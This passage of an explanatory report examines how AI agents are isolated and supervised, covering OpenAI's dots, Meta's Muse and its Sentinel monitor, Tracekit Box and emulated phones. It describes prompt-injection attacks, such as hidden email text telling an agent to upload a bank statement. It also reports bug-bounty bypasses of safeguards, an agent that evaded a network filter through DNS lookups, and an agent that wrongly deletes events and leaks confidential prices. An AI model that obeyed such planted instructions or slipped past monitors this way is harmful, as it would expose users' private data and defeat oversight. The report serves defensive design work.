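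The runtime provides two places for the agent to work, an isolate and a container. An isolate is a light compartment inside a running process, and it suits jobs such as editing files or processing data. A container provides full Linux for jobs that need ordinary Linux programs or a package manager, and the runtime connects the virtual file system to it. The toolkit guides the model's choice between them for each job.

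In the three-hour task, the twelve edited files would be in the database, so they would survive if the container were reclaimed. The test would still be lost, because storing files separately does not save a running process. The agent would presumably have to reinstall any software it had installed in the container outside the connected folders. Cloudflare's announcement includes no timings, but connecting a database to a container as a file system could well slow down work with many small files.

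Kubernetes Agent Sandbox addresses the delay when a machine starts. Kubernetes is a widely used system for running containers across many computers. It was built mainly for services with interchangeable copies, whereas an agent's machine has its own files and cannot simply be swapped for another. Agent Sandbox adds a type of object for such machines. Podala Narasimha describes it as intended for isolated workloads that exist as a single copy, keep their state and have a stable identity.

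The project also provides pools of machines started in advance. An administrator writes a machine template and sets up a pool from it. A new session claims a running machine from the pool, so the user doesn't wait for one to boot.

A pool helps only with new sessions, because its machines contain none of the user's data. A returning session would still need its old disk or a fresh copy of its files. The pool also takes up memory while nobody is using it. Podala Narasimha argues that giving every session its own machine is practical only if machines are fast to obtain, but he reports no measurements of how much time the pools save.

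### What a kept disk also keeps

A persistent disk preserves a malicious package or a wrong system setting along with the agent's work. A full memory snapshot also preserves malicious software that was running only in memory, which a reboot would have removed.

Podala Narasimha recommends a new sandbox for each session and warns that a sandbox that persists across users lets one session contaminate another. For example, the first user's agent may leave a file containing an instruction that the second user's agent later reads.

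The three common policies are to start a clean machine for every task (*fresh machines*), to keep everything on the machine (*persistent machines*), and to return the machine to a saved snapshot at regular intervals. To compare them, suppose a malicious package arrives at noon on Monday, at the start of a three-hour task, and nobody notices it until noon on Friday.

| Policy | How long the package stays | What the user loses at each reset |
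|---|---|---|
| Fresh machine for each task | 3 hours | Everything not saved elsewhere |
| Return every midnight to Sunday's snapshot | 12 hours | Everything from that day not saved elsewhere |
| Persistent machine | 96 hours | Nothing |

The second policy works only because the snapshot is older than the infection. If the administrator had updated the snapshot on Monday evening, each nightly reset would have put the package back. An old snapshot is more likely to be clean, but its software is out of date and has known security flaws, so someone has to rebuild it occasionally from trusted sources. A malicious package can steal whatever the machine has access to within three hours, so a short machine lifetime limits only damage that takes longer.

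Claude Code in the cloud combines the first two policies by giving each session a fresh VM that starts from the environment's snapshot. Software that Claude installs during a session does not carry over to other sessions, so the agent's mistakes can't spread that way. But if the setup script installs a malicious package, every new session in that environment will contain it for about a week, and rebuilding the snapshot will install it again if the script still includes it. If a business shares one environment among its staff, this would affect everybody who uses it.

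The other route for contamination in Claude Code is the repository. A project can contain standing instructions for the agent, in a file called `CLAUDE.md`, and commands that run automatically whenever a session starts. Every fresh VM receives both with its copy of the project. If a misled agent adds a harmful line to one of these files and the programmer accepts the change, every later session will receive that line, even on a clean machine. Anthropic lets a session push only to its own working branch, which keeps its changes separate from the main version until the programmer has had a chance to catch the harmful line.

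The conversation record can also carry contamination. Reopening an expired session gives the agent a fresh VM, but it also restores the text of the page that misled the agent if that text is still in the record. Podala Narasimha similarly points out that when agents keep notes or summaries between sessions, one successful injection can influence all later sessions. Cleaning up after an attack therefore means starting a new conversation on a new machine and checking the agent's stored notes.

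For programming, fresh machines seem the best default, because the results go to a repository that people can review and the rest is usually easy to rebuild. But some development environments take so long to set up that users will want to keep them. Google Labs' *AgentBridge*, an experiment in sending an agent's commands to different machines, recommends throwaway machines for many parallel jobs and persistent ones for more complex set-ups. It lists E2B among the throwaway machines, although E2B will keep a paused machine for years, so whether a machine is kept depends more on the customer's choices than on the product.

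The same experiment can also send commands to the user's own computer. A small program there checks a cloud queue for jobs every three seconds, runs each one in a temporary folder and then deletes the folder. Deleting the folder does not undo changes a command made elsewhere on the computer. Google Labs suggests running the jobs in containers to restrict them further.

A personal assistant is harder to reset because much of its value comes from what it has accumulated about the user, and a fresh machine for every request would have to get that information from somewhere. Instinct evidently stores some of it outside any one machine. Libero Quotidiano reports that a user disconnected the assistant from a Google account and still received a summary of their emails a few hours later. The assistant said it had stored the messages as plain text for later searches. An assistant's account of its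 own storage is weak evidence, but Instinct's terms of service allow the company to keep using data it indexed before the user disconnected a service. Deleting the rented machine would not delete that data, and users have to follow a separate procedure to remove it.

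## OpenAI's dots and Microsoft's Cloud PCs for agents: a separate machine, but whose accounts?

A personal assistant such as Instinct does much of its work in its user's email, calendar and shopping accounts. Those accounts are on other companies' servers, so an agent that can sign in to them can damage them from any machine, however well isolated. OpenAI and Microsoft both offer agents a separate computer in the cloud. OpenAI's dots, which are assistants inside ChatGPT, mostly use their user's accounts there, while Microsoft's Windows 365 for Agents gives an agent its own identity.

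### One cloud computer for each dot

OpenAI launched dots on September 29, 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* calls them "always-on agents built to handle everything". The user gives a dot a goal, and the dot keeps working on it between conversations. Subscribers to ChatGPT's Pro and Business Premium plans got dots first, and Plus subscribers followed on December 2.

Each dot has its own virtual machine in the cloud. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI announces ChatGPT Dots*, this machine is separate from the user's computer and does not contain the user's local files. The dot keeps working when the user closes ChatGPT. As Riley reports in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* (2026), users can open the cloud computer at any time to watch what the dot is doing. They can also let a dot work directly on their laptop, but then the cloud machine no longer keeps it away from their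 local files.

A dot gets most of its access through plugins, which connect it to more than 4,000 apps. A plugin uses an app's programming interface, a fixed list of requests that the app accepts from other software, such as "find messages from this sender" or "create an event". For websites, the dot has a cloud browser, an ordinary web browser that runs on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI advises users to prefer a connected app when it can complete the task directly.

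When a dot has no task, it looks for ways to help, which OpenAI calls proactive research. Its connections to the user's apps are read-only during this research, so it can't send a message or change anything. Riley describes an early tester who had forgotten to bill a publication. His dot noticed, prepared the invoice and waited for his approval before sending it. If the amount had been wrong, he could have corrected the draft before the publication saw it.

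A dot with read-only access can still read a malicious email, and it could remember a hidden instruction until a later task allows the dot to follow it. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that its defences against such instructions "do not eliminate" the risk.

### A hidden password still opens the account

Since December 2, dots have been able to sign in to some websites with the user's saved logins. These can come from ChatGPT's password manager, the password manager on the user's phone, or 1Password, a separate product. With 1Password, the user picks the login, checks the website's address and approves. The browser then receives the password, but the model doesn't.

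This prevents a malicious page from tricking the model into revealing a password, because the model never receives it. SideKernel protects the user's Claude login on the same principle.

After the login, however, the website no longer needs the password, because it recognises the browser by a cookie, a small piece of data stored there when the user signed in. Xcelcor reports that a dot stays signed in until the session expires, so the user doesn't have to approve a login at every visit. Notebookcheck points out that anyone who obtains such a cookie can enter the account without the password or the second factor (the extra code many sites ask for). The cookie is also on a machine that keeps running while the user's laptop is shut. Users can sign the dot out by clearing its cookies in ChatGPT's settings.

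Hiding the password therefore does little to limit the dot's mistakes, because once it is signed in to a mailbox, it can delete a message as easily as if it knew the password. Its actions there are limited by the account's permissions and by OpenAI's software, which blocks some actions and refers others to the user.

### Actions that need the user's consent

OpenAI describes several layers of control over a connected app. The user's agreement with the app's provider, such as an email company, determines which account ChatGPT can use and with what permissions. Action controls determine which of the app's actions are available, and app permissions determine when ChatGPT must ask before using one. Users can also set Custom Rules, which, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act* (2026), sort actions into those the dot may take alone,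 those that need approval and those it may never take.

An action that could affect the user's accounts or share information must also pass an automatic check called auto-review. A separate monitoring system can pause or stop a dot if it detects a safety problem.

The user has to take over for the most sensitive actions, rather than just approve them. OpenAI's examples, which Xcelcor quotes, are changing a password and transferring money. Dots are supposed to ask before they make a payment or a booking.

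The rule for deletion is less clear. At the launch, Tom's Guide reported that dots needed the user's approval to delete a file, send a message or spend money. In December, its article *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot* still advised users to tell their dots to ask before deleting files, cancelling services or changing account settings. For anyone who connects important files, requiring approval for deletion in Custom Rules is safer than assuming that the dot will ask.

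An instruction to the dot is also weaker than a restriction on its account. Tom's Guide notes that telling a dot to keep something private doesn't take away its access. The model may misinterpret the instruction, or a malicious email may cause it to do something else. But if the account has no permission to delete files, the provider will refuse any deletion the model attempts.

Some of the restrictions have gaps. ChatGPT can keep a synced copy of an app's contents to search, and OpenAI warns that controls on direct actions in the app don't necessarily apply to information from that copy. Disconnecting the app prevents new access, but the dot keeps what it has already stored, and users can't view or delete its memories one by one. Instinct's users had much the same problem with their emails.

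Pausing a dot may not stop its scheduled tasks or work it has passed to other OpenAI agents, such as Codex. A user who notices a mistake may need to stop these individually.

The best evidence on how often the model itself makes such mistakes comes from OpenAI, which tested GPT-6 Astra, the model behind dots, on difficult business tasks in which an agent might expose confidential information, share a dashboard too widely or delete data. OpenAI reports that Astra produced unintended outcomes 89 percent less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, and 74.7 percent less often than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. For every 100 unintended outcomes from Sol, there would be about 43 from Fable 5.1 and 11 from Astra. Extra confirmation and automated review reduced the number further.

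This is a large improvement, but the benchmark is internal and the percentages are relative, so a user can't work out from them how many mistakes to expect in a month of ordinary email. An always-on agent also takes many more actions than a chatbot that responds only when prompted, so it may make more errors in total even if its error rate is lower.

Asking the user to approve every action wouldn't solve this, because people stop reading the requests, as Anthropic found with Claude Code. It seems better to ask only before actions that are hard to undo. An agent can move an email to the trash without asking, since the user can move it back, but it should need consent to empty the trash or to send a message to somebody outside the company.

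### A Windows desktop for an agent

Microsoft's Windows 365 service rents out Cloud PCs, which are Windows computers that run in Microsoft's data centres. An employee normally connects to one from a laptop. In November 2025, Microsoft introduced a preview of Windows 365 for Agents, which provides Cloud PCs to agents.

The agent has its own identity in Microsoft Entra, the service many companies use to manage employees' accounts. Administrators set policies for its machine through Intune, which many already use to manage staff laptops. An IT department can therefore treat the agent much like a new employee, with a computer, a login and limited permissions.

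A whole Windows desktop is useful to an agent because many business programs have no programming interface. An insurer might still process claims in a twenty-year-old Windows program that works only through its windows, menus and buttons. No plugin can connect to it, and the Linux machines that suit coding agents generally can't run it. On a Windows desktop, the harness can send the model pictures of the screen, and the model can click and type as an employee would.

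This lets agents use old software without anyone having to rewrite it, but it also makes the agents harder to supervise. To delete a record through a plugin, an agent has to request the deletion by name, so an administrator can block that request. On a desktop, the harness receives only an instruction to click at a certain point on the screen, so a safety check can recognise the deletion only by working out from the screen image what the button does.

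The claims program's own permissions are more reliable here. If the agent's account may view claims but not delete them, the program will block a deletion even if the agent clicks the delete button. But if the agent uses a claims manager's login, it can do everything the manager can.

OpenAI is also moving towards separate accounts for this kind of work. It previewed specialist dots alongside the personal ones. An employer sets up each specialist dot for a single job, with its own identity and credentials. OpenAI has tested them internally on jobs including procurement and invoice processing. Riley reports that the first customers will run small pilots, and that Microsoft is working with OpenAI to let companies manage these agents through Agent 365, Microsoft's system for governing agents.

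### One misunderstanding, two accounts

Ana runs a catering company. A client called Harbour has cancelled a wedding, and on Thursday night Ana tells her agent to clear next week's Harbour meetings and let everybody know. There are three. But Ana's company also has a kitchen on Harbour Street, and the agent includes the 11 meetings scheduled there. It deletes all 14 events from her calendar and emails the 23 people invited. To be helpful, it attaches the latest planning file, which contains the prices Ana pays her suppliers.

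In the first version, the agent uses Ana's account, so it has full access to her mailbox, calendar and files. She discovers the mistake on Friday morning and restores the agent's virtual machine from Wednesday's snapshot. This resets the machine's disk, but her calendar is still missing 14 events because it is stored on the calendar provider's servers, and the emails are still in 23 inboxes.

Restoring the snapshot could even make things worse. If the agent kept its list of sent messages on that disk, the restore erases the list too, and the agent may email all 23 people again when it resumes the task.

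Ana may be able to recover the events if her provider keeps deleted ones for a while, much as Apple's support staff recovered Davidov's photos from iCloud. She can't take back the emails, so she has to write to 23 people to explain, and her suppliers' prices are no longer confidential.

In the second version, the agent has its own account, with an address such as bookings@ at Ana's company. The account can view her calendar but not change it, and can open only the files in a folder of menus. The agent misunderstands her in the same way.

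| What the agent tries to do | With Ana's account | With its own account | After restoring the snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete 14 calendar events | All 14 disappear | The calendar provider refuses | Deleted events stay deleted |
| Email 23 people | They get a message from Ana | They get a message from the agent | Sent messages stay sent |
| Attach the planning file | The suppliers' prices leak | The agent can't open the file | Leaked prices stay leaked |
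| Save a wrong schedule on its own disk | The file is saved | The file is saved | The file disappears |

The separate account prevents the deletions and the leak. The agent still sends the false cancellations, because it can find the guests' addresses in the calendar and is allowed to send email. The damage may be a little smaller, since a guest who gets an odd message from a booking agent might check with Ana before changing plans.

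To stop the emails as well, Ana would need to approve them before they go out. Tom's Guide recommends that users approve the exact wording and recipients of each message, and that one approval should not cover later messages. Ana would probably have said yes to a request that read only "Notify the Harbour guests?", but a list of 23 names for three meetings would have given her a good chance of spotting the mistake.

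The account's narrow permissions protected Ana's calendar and prices, and not every separate account is so limited. If she had given bookings@ full control of her mailbox, calendar and files, the agent could have done almost everything it did with her own login. A borrowed account can be fairly safe too, if the provider lets her connect it with read-only permission. Separate accounts help mainly because they start with very little access, so Ana has to decide what to add instead of thinking of everything the agent shouldn't touch, as she must with her own login.

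### What a separate identity gains and costs

A separate identity also leaves a clearer record. If an agent signs in as Ana through a browser, the mail provider's log will probably show that Ana sent 23 messages at 2 a.m. The dot's own Activity view lists what it did, but a client or an auditor who only has the provider's log can't tell whether Ana or the agent sent them. With a separate account, the log shows the agent as the sender. Ana can also disable that account without locking herself out of her own. OpenAI's *Securing persistent agents like OpenClaw at OpenAI*, which describes how the company runs such agents itself, includes agent identity and observability (the means to see what an agent has done) among the measures OpenAI combines.

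The drawback is that the agent knows less and can do less. Ana's mailbox may contain ten years of correspondence, including a note that one supplier never takes meetings before noon. An agent that can't read it might propose nine o'clock. Ana could forward the relevant messages, but finding them is part of the work she wanted to hand over. If she gives the agent access to the whole mailbox instead, it becomes more useful, but the leak of her suppliers' prices becomes possible again.

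Other people may also treat the agent differently. A supplier who answers Ana within the hour might ignore a message from an unfamiliar address, and some services deal only with the account holder.

Manus Cue and Google's Gemini Agents belong to a group of assistants that can have such things as their own email address, phone number or wallet. A wallet can limit losses from mistakes, because an agent with $100 in its wallet and no other way to pay can waste at most $100. Dots, however, can pay in more than one way. Purchases through ChatGPT Wallet need the user's approval and a biometric check, such as a fingerprint, but a dot can also make approved purchases with a card that the user has saved on a shop's website. The loss is then limited only by what the card allows.

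Responsibility can become less clear when an agent has its own account. If bookings@ orders 500 chairs instead of 50, the log will show which account placed the order, but maybe not whether Ana asked for 500, a colleague changed the number, or the agent misread an email. When the agent uses Ana's login, the record is misleading, but it at least identifies a person who has to sort out the problem. If six employees share one agent, each could reasonably assume that somebody else was checking its orders.

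A company can deal with most of this by naming one employee as the owner of each agent's account and recording who requested each task. Companies commonly do both for their existing shared accounts, and neither makes the agent less useful. A separate account is therefore the better choice for a job such as processing invoices, where the company knows in advance which records the agent needs.

A separate account is harder to recommend for a personal assistant, because the assistant's value depends on knowing a great deal about one person. Most people will probably let it use their own accounts. They can still connect their mailbox as read-only where the provider allows it, have the assistant prepare drafts, and press "send" themselves.

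## Meta's Muse: a cloud computer whose outgoing traffic needs approval

The limited permissions on Ana's agent's account protected her calendar and her suppliers' prices, but the agent was allowed to send email, so the false cancellations still went out. Meta's personal agent, Muse, can't send anything from its machine until a separate program there approves it.

Meta launched Muse in the United States on September 8, 2026. People message it in its own app or WhatsApp, and it can send emails, book travel, fill in forms and shop. Each user gets a virtual machine, called Muse Secure VM, in Meta's cloud, and Muse keeps working there after the user closes the app. The Straits Times' *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports* cites an estimate of 2.8 million downloads in the first two weeks, so a flaw in the design could affect many people.

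### Two compartments on one machine

*How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) describes a design that assumes the agent may be under attack. Meta divides the Linux virtual machine in two. Muse's harness, the user's working files and every program Muse runs are in a container that Meta calls the runtime cell. The credentials and the programs that monitor Muse are outside it. An administrator inside the cell counts as an ordinary user outside it, and the kernel blocks some system calls from the cell.

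One of those programs uses separate models to check everything that goes to or from Muse's main model for prompt injection and other threats. Another is Sentinel, which Meta calls an agent in its own right. Meta says that nothing Muse does reaches the internet without Sentinel's approval. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Muse suggests an action, and Sentinel allows it, blocks it or asks the user.

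SiliconANGLE reports that Sentinel looks for an existing policy that authorises the traffic, so it doesn't ask for approval every time. Users can let Muse read their mail but not send it, and can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period of time.

Meta also says that Muse can use passwords without seeing them, including those the user types into its browser. *Zuckerberg’s Persistent Assistant*, a newsletter article from the week after the launch, explains that the model works with placeholders and that the real credentials replace them only at the network boundary. As with the passwords that dots never see, this keeps the password from being stolen, but the account can still be misused.

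Payments are protected in a similar way. Link, a payment service from Stripe, generates a card number that works only once, so thieves can't reuse it if a shop leaks it. This doesn't prevent Muse from buying the wrong item, but Link also offers free returns on eligible purchases, which would probably help more in that case.

Muse also shows the user an audit trail of everything it has done and plans to do. SideKernel and dots now have their own versions of hidden credentials, so Meta's claim that no other agent has the protections built into Muse's machine is no longer true, at least for credentials.

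### One hostile email, three networks

Isolation alone doesn't stop data theft, because the agent and the data are inside the same isolated environment. Podala Narasimha's three conditions for serious harm were untrusted text, private data and a way to send something out. A personal assistant that reads and answers its user's mail meets all three in normal use.

The model also cannot reliably recognise an attack. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* acknowledges that an earlier version of the model behind Muse is susceptible to prompt injection when it works as an agent.

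Suppose Marta is moving house and asks her agent to go through her unread mail and collect quotes from removal companies. Her mailbox also contains a bank statement that she sent to her new landlord. One email, from a company called Swift, includes an instruction in white text on a white background for AI assistants to upload the customer's latest bank statement to Swift's website. Marta can't see the instruction, but the agent reads it and treats it as part of the task.

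With an **open network**, the agent finds the statement Marta wanted to keep private and uploads it, even though the hypervisor works correctly and nothing else escapes from the virtual machine.

With a **list of permitted addresses**, the agent can reach only Marta's email provider, her calendar and two shops. The upload fails because Swift's website isn't on the list. But the agent also can't open any honest removal company's website, so it can't do the comparison Marta asked for.

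With **approval of each request**, a program holds the upload until Marta approves it. As with Ana's emails, the prompt has to show what data would be sent. Marta would probably agree to "Allow a connection to Swift Removals?", but not to "Upload your August bank statement to Swift Removals?"

Asking Marta to approve every request would also take too long. If the agent makes 300 outgoing requests a day and she spends five seconds on each, she spends 25 minutes a day approving them. If standing permissions cover 95 percent of the requests, she has to review only 15, which takes a little over a minute. Any practical version of this design therefore relies heavily on standing permissions, and an attacker will try to use requests that those permissions already allow.

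### When the data leaves through a permitted service

The white text could instead contain an instruction to attach the bank statement to the agent's reply, supposedly for a credit check. The statement would then go to Marta's own email provider, which the agent contacts all day, and from there to Swift.

The list of permitted addresses is useless here because Marta's email provider has to be on it for the agent to read her mail. Requiring approval for each new address doesn't help for the same reason. The control has to apply to sending an email and take account of the recipient and the attachment.

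Muse has such a control. It distinguishes reading mail from sending it, and by default it asks the user before sending. If Marta sees the recipient and the attachment, she has a fair chance of stopping the theft.

She may not see them, though. After the tenth request for a quote, she might well allow the agent to write to removal companies about quotes for the rest of the week. This permission is narrow, since it limits the task, the service and the period. But it also covers the attack, because Swift appears to be a removal company writing about a quote.

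Marta could forbid attachments, but the agent could still copy the figures into the text of the email. A fixed rule can't judge well whether a bank balance belongs in a message, so either she or a second model has to read it.

A more reliable fix is to remove one of the three conditions. One session could read the strangers' emails, with no access to the rest of the mailbox and no way to send anything out. It would pass only the company name, price and date of each quote to a second session, which would write the replies without reading the emails. The second session couldn't answer a removal company's question unless someone passed it along, but that inconvenience to Marta seems acceptable when the mailbox is full of bank statements.

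### Following a secret through Tracekit Box

*Tracekit Box*, a system for coding agents rather than personal assistants, shows in detail how an agent can use a secret without having it. It runs each job in a Firecracker microVM, and its developer, Bravish Ghosh, has published the code.

The microVM has no network card. Its only connection is a direct channel to the host, where a proxy handles every web request. The proxy looks up each site's address itself, so programs in the guest never do. This closes a gap, because a lookup can carry data out inside the name being looked up. An OpenAI agent got past a network filter this way in 2026. The proxy also refuses addresses on the operator's private network, even if the list of permitted sites would allow them.

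If a site isn't on the list, the proxy by default holds the connection for up to two minutes while a person on the host decides whether to allow it. Nothing inside the guest can approve the connection. The proxy allows at most 16 requests to wait at once and 30 new ones a minute, so a misbehaving agent can't flood the person with thousands of requests.

Suppose the agent needs a token for GitHub. The operator gives the token to the host and binds it to one destination, `api.github.com`, and to one header (a labelled line at the start of a web request). Then:

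1. The guest receives a placeholder, `tkbox_GH_` followed by 32 random-looking characters.
2. The agent puts the placeholder in its request to GitHub, as it would the real token.
3. The proxy checks the destination and the header, replaces the placeholder with the real token and sends the request on.
4. If GitHub's answer happens to repeat the token, the proxy blanks it out before the answer reaches the guest.

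If a hostile web page gets the agent to send its GitHub token to an attacker, the attacker receives only the placeholder, which is useless. The proxy blocks even the placeholder on connections it can read, which by default are unencrypted connections and connections to sites with a secret bound to them. On other encrypted connections, the proxy can see only which site the agent is contacting. An operator can have the proxy read all encrypted connections, but this breaks programs that accept only one particular encryption certificate.

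A separate program on the host, called the signer, must approve each connection and each command the host starts in the guest. It also signs a record of its decisions. If the signer stops responding, nothing more runs or connects. The agent's work comes back as a list of changes, which the system writes to the real project only after the signer has approved every file. Changes to files that control later automatic jobs need the operator's explicit consent. Reviewing a copy before changing the originals would have saved Davidov's photos, and here a program does part of that review.

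#### Tests and overhead

Ghosh ran 13 checks of the whole system on a real host, and all passed. In one, a test server received the real token in the correct header while the guest had only the placeholder. In another, the guest put the placeholder in a different header, and the proxy blocked the request. The full set took 28.5 seconds, including downloading the guest's software and booting it.

He also fuzzed the parts that read data from the guest, feeding them huge numbers of malformed inputs. This produced nine findings, all since fixed. In the worst, an oddly written request sent through a permitted connection might have carried the real secret to another site, while the record named only the permitted one. It is encouraging that the tests found this, but it also shows that a design that looks secure on paper had a flaw in exactly the place it was meant to protect.

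The overhead is unknown because Ghosh has not measured boot time, proxy speed or how much each signed decision adds. The checks of individual controls were not speed tests, but most took about a tenth of a second or less, which suggests that the delay is small compared with a model's response time. Nobody has yet put a capable agent in the box and told it to escape. The 13 checks are scripted attacks, so they cover only the methods their author thought of.

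#### What a permitted site receives

The most important limit, which Ghosh describes himself, is that the system controls which sites the agent may contact but not what it sends them. If Marta's email provider were on the list, the proxy would let her bank statement through, and the signed record would show an ordinary connection to her provider. Some permitted sites can also relay data elsewhere. One service that programmers use to download packages fetches them from whatever address is in the request, so an agent could use it to send the project's data to a stranger.

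Hiding secrets and controlling destinations therefore protect passwords much better than they protect documents, because a password needs to go to only one place and the agent never has to read it. Marta's agent has to read her mail to be useful, and the mail may legitimately go to almost anyone.

The signed record can show that nobody altered the entries afterwards, but not that the job was harmless. In the set-up Ghosh tested, the agent in the guest could not forge entries, but another program running under the same user's account on the host could have.

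### What outsiders found in Muse

Most public information about Muse's defences comes from Meta, but outside researchers have tested several of them and broken some. Meta pays up to $300,000 for reports of security flaws, and up to $130,000 for a prompt injection that affects one user.

eWEEK's *Meta Muse $300,000 Bug Bounty Security Flaw Explained* summarises what Meta disclosed on November 2. Researchers had sent in more than 630 reports, of which Meta accepted 64 as valid, and it had paid about $1.2 million. It described five of the findings:

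| What the researcher found | Reward |
|---|---|
| An outsider could read conversations and access tokens on Meta's test machines | $300,000 |
| A web page posing as Muse's own browsing tool got it to do things its safeguards should have blocked | $90,000 |
| Specially formatted text got one-time passcodes past the filter that hides them in emails | $90,000 |
| A malicious Android app could potentially obtain credentials | $50,000 |
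| An attacker with access to a Mac could misuse Muse's automatic updates | $1,000 |

The largest reward was for a flaw unrelated to the model. A service trusted any request that carried a certain header, because only a program on the same machine was supposed to add it. After Meta moved the system and put a second proxy in front of it, requests from outside could carry the header too. The researcher found this about four months before the launch, on machines that Meta's staff were using for tests, and Meta shut the service down.

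TechRadar's *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* reports that the security firm NebuSec later used a malicious web page and a series of flaws to defeat both Sentinel and the credential store on a user's virtual machine. Meta fixed the flaws before NebuSec published them, and there is no sign that anyone had used them in an attack.

This result shows the weakness of keeping the guard on the same machine as the agent. The runtime cell is a container, so one kernel flaw can be enough to reach both Sentinel and the credentials. Tracekit Box does this better by keeping the proxy and the real secrets on the host, behind the hypervisor, so an attacker would need to break out of the virtual machine to reach them. Meta's arrangement has the advantage of keeping each user's secrets on that user's own machine, and NebuSec did not show a way to reach other users in this test.

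NebuSec could also alter the stored conversations and memories. If Muse keeps its audit trail on the same machine, an attacker with this much control could presumably alter that too, so Marta couldn't rely on it.

Koebler (2026), in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse 'VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch*, reports a flaw in the virtual machine's isolation that could have let a Muse user reach sensitive internal Meta databases.

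So the claim that nothing gets out without Sentinel's approval describes what Meta intended, and it was false for at least one version of the product. Fixing 64 flaws is good evidence that the bounty works, but weaker evidence of how many flaws remain.

### Models that err and users who tire

One objection to this arrangement is that it uses one model to check another. If hostile text can mislead Muse, similar text might mislead the model checking it. Meta largely accepts this. Sheasha writes that Muse will still make mistakes, but expects the safety systems to make them rarer and less damaging.

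The objection applies more strongly to the models that look for injected instructions than to Sentinel's check of a request against a permission the user has already given. An attacker may have little to manipulate in that check. After the finding about the fake browsing tool, Meta reported that its classifiers now detect the original trick and 100 variations of it. eWEEK notes that nobody outside Meta has confirmed this and that Meta gave no rate of false alarms. Without that rate, readers can't tell how well the classifiers distinguish attacks from ordinary web pages, since a classifier that flagged every page would also detect all 100 variations.

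Fixed rules seem right for secrets and destinations, and a model seems right for the contents of messages, where no rule is good enough. The model will miss some attacks, but adding it forces an attacker to get past two obstacles instead of one.

The other objection is that people stop reading what they approve, as Anthropic found with Claude Code. Meta's executives told Axios that, for this reason, Muse asks the user to approve sensitive actions but lets lower-risk ones proceed if the user has authorised them before.

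A flaw that came to light in September could have given an attacker access to a user's virtual machine, according to Asianet Newsable's *META Stock Drops 3.4%*. The attack required the user to ask Muse to summarise a malicious page and then press "allow" on a security notice. Meta first rated the problem SEV-2 on its internal scale, then said this was a mistake and lowered it to SEV-3. It responded to the flaw by making the warning more prominent.

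The lower rating is defensible if one expects people to read warnings. But somebody who has just asked for a summary wants to get past the notice and read it. A bigger notice will stop some people. If Meta's software finds strong evidence that a page is malicious, refusing to open it would protect the rest, though this would also block a few harmless pages.

### Keeping Meta out

The last objection is that a user who connects email, a calendar, shopping accounts and health data to Muse puts them all on one company's computers. Meta replies that each person's machine is separate, and that it doesn't share the conversations or the machine's contents with its advertising systems. It also says people can opt out of having their interactions train its models, but by default Meta can use what they send to the model.

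These promises don't limit what Meta is able to do. According to *Zuckerberg's Persistent Assistant*, company policy, not encryption, keeps employees out of users' machines. Meta addresses this with a second product, Muse Confidential VM.

Unlike the virtual machines described so far, which protect the host from the guest, a confidential virtual machine protects the guest from the host. Whoever controls the hypervisor can normally read everything in a guest's memory. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor encrypts that memory with a key the hypervisor can't obtain, and decrypts it only inside the chip. If the disk is also encrypted, a copy of it is useless without the key. WIRED, which saw a draft of Meta's technical paper, reports that users will keep their access keys on their own devices. Moxie Marlinspike, who created the encrypted messaging app Signal, is working on the system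 with Meta.

In designs of this kind, the user's phone usually hands over a key only after getting signed proof from the processor of which software has started on the machine. Without this proof, the operator could start an altered system that copies everything as soon as the user unlocks it.

These measures address a dishonest employee at Meta, an intruder in its data centre or a government that orders it to hand over a disk. They don't help with Swift's email. The agent has to read Marta's mail unencrypted to work with it, so it would still find the bank statement and attach it to the reply. NVIDIA's *IP Protection Security Architecture with FLARE and Confidential Computing* likewise says that a confidential virtual machine isn't enough by itself to protect a company's AI models, because data can still leak over the network or through an altered program inside the machine.

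It might not have stopped someone from exploiting the $300,000 flaw either. The researcher got a running service to accept an outsider's request, and a running machine has already decrypted its data, so anyone it accepts as the user can read it.

Data sent to the model is harder to protect than data on the disk. In the current version, Muse sends some data out of the virtual machine for the model to process. If the model runs on ordinary servers, Meta could in principle read Marta's mail there, however well it had encrypted her machine. The promise that not even Meta can see her conversations holds only if the model has equivalent protection.

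The machine may also be less persistent. If only Marta has the key and her virtual machine restarts at 3 a.m., the agent may be unable to work until her phone supplies the key again. If she loses the phone, she could also lose the machine's contents, unless Meta provides a way to recover the key that doesn't also give Meta access.

Muse shipped in September without the Confidential VM, which Meta promised for later in 2026. Meta does not appear to have released it since, although the evidence is thin. It has also said that it will publish the design and submit it to independent audits, but has not given a date for either. The audits matter more than usual because Meta also writes the software that runs inside the encrypted machine, and Marta cannot inspect it herself.

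## The Android emulator as a place to train and test phone agents

Marta's bank statement was at risk because her agent worked with her real mail. Researchers measuring how often a phone agent makes serious mistakes need a phone that holds nothing valuable and that they can reset to the same state hundreds of times. They often use an emulated Android phone.

### What is inside the virtual phone

An emulated phone has a system image and a user-data disk. The system image contains Android, including its kernel and preinstalled apps. The user-data disk holds everything added later, such as new apps, messages, photos and settings.

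Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *MobileGym*, examined the emulator set-up of AndroidWorld, a widely used collection of test tasks for phone agents. The system image took up 9.5 GB and each phone's user-data disk about 1 GB. Several phones can share one system image, so each additional phone needs only about 1 GB more disk space.

The emulator would be slow if it had to imitate the phone's processor in software, so developers usually choose a version of Android built for the host's kind of processor, which lets the host run most of the phone's instructions directly. On Linux this depends on KVM, which Firecracker also uses. *How to Run Android in a Sandbox*, a guide from the cloud machine provider Freestyle, sets up a virtual Pixel 7 with 2 GB of memory that starts in about a minute. A person can watch the phone's screen in a web browser and take over from the agent.

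### One step of the agent's loop

Suppose an agent has filled in the form for a new contact and now has to press "Save". The harness controls the phone through Android Debug Bridge (adb), the standard developer tool for sending commands to an Android device.

1. The harness uses adb to take a screenshot. It may also fetch a list of the elements on the screen, with each button's label and position, which Android provides for accessibility tools such as screen readers.
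2. The harness sends the goal, the screenshot and the list to the model. The model chooses to tap "Save", which is 540 pixels from the left edge and 1,200 from the top.
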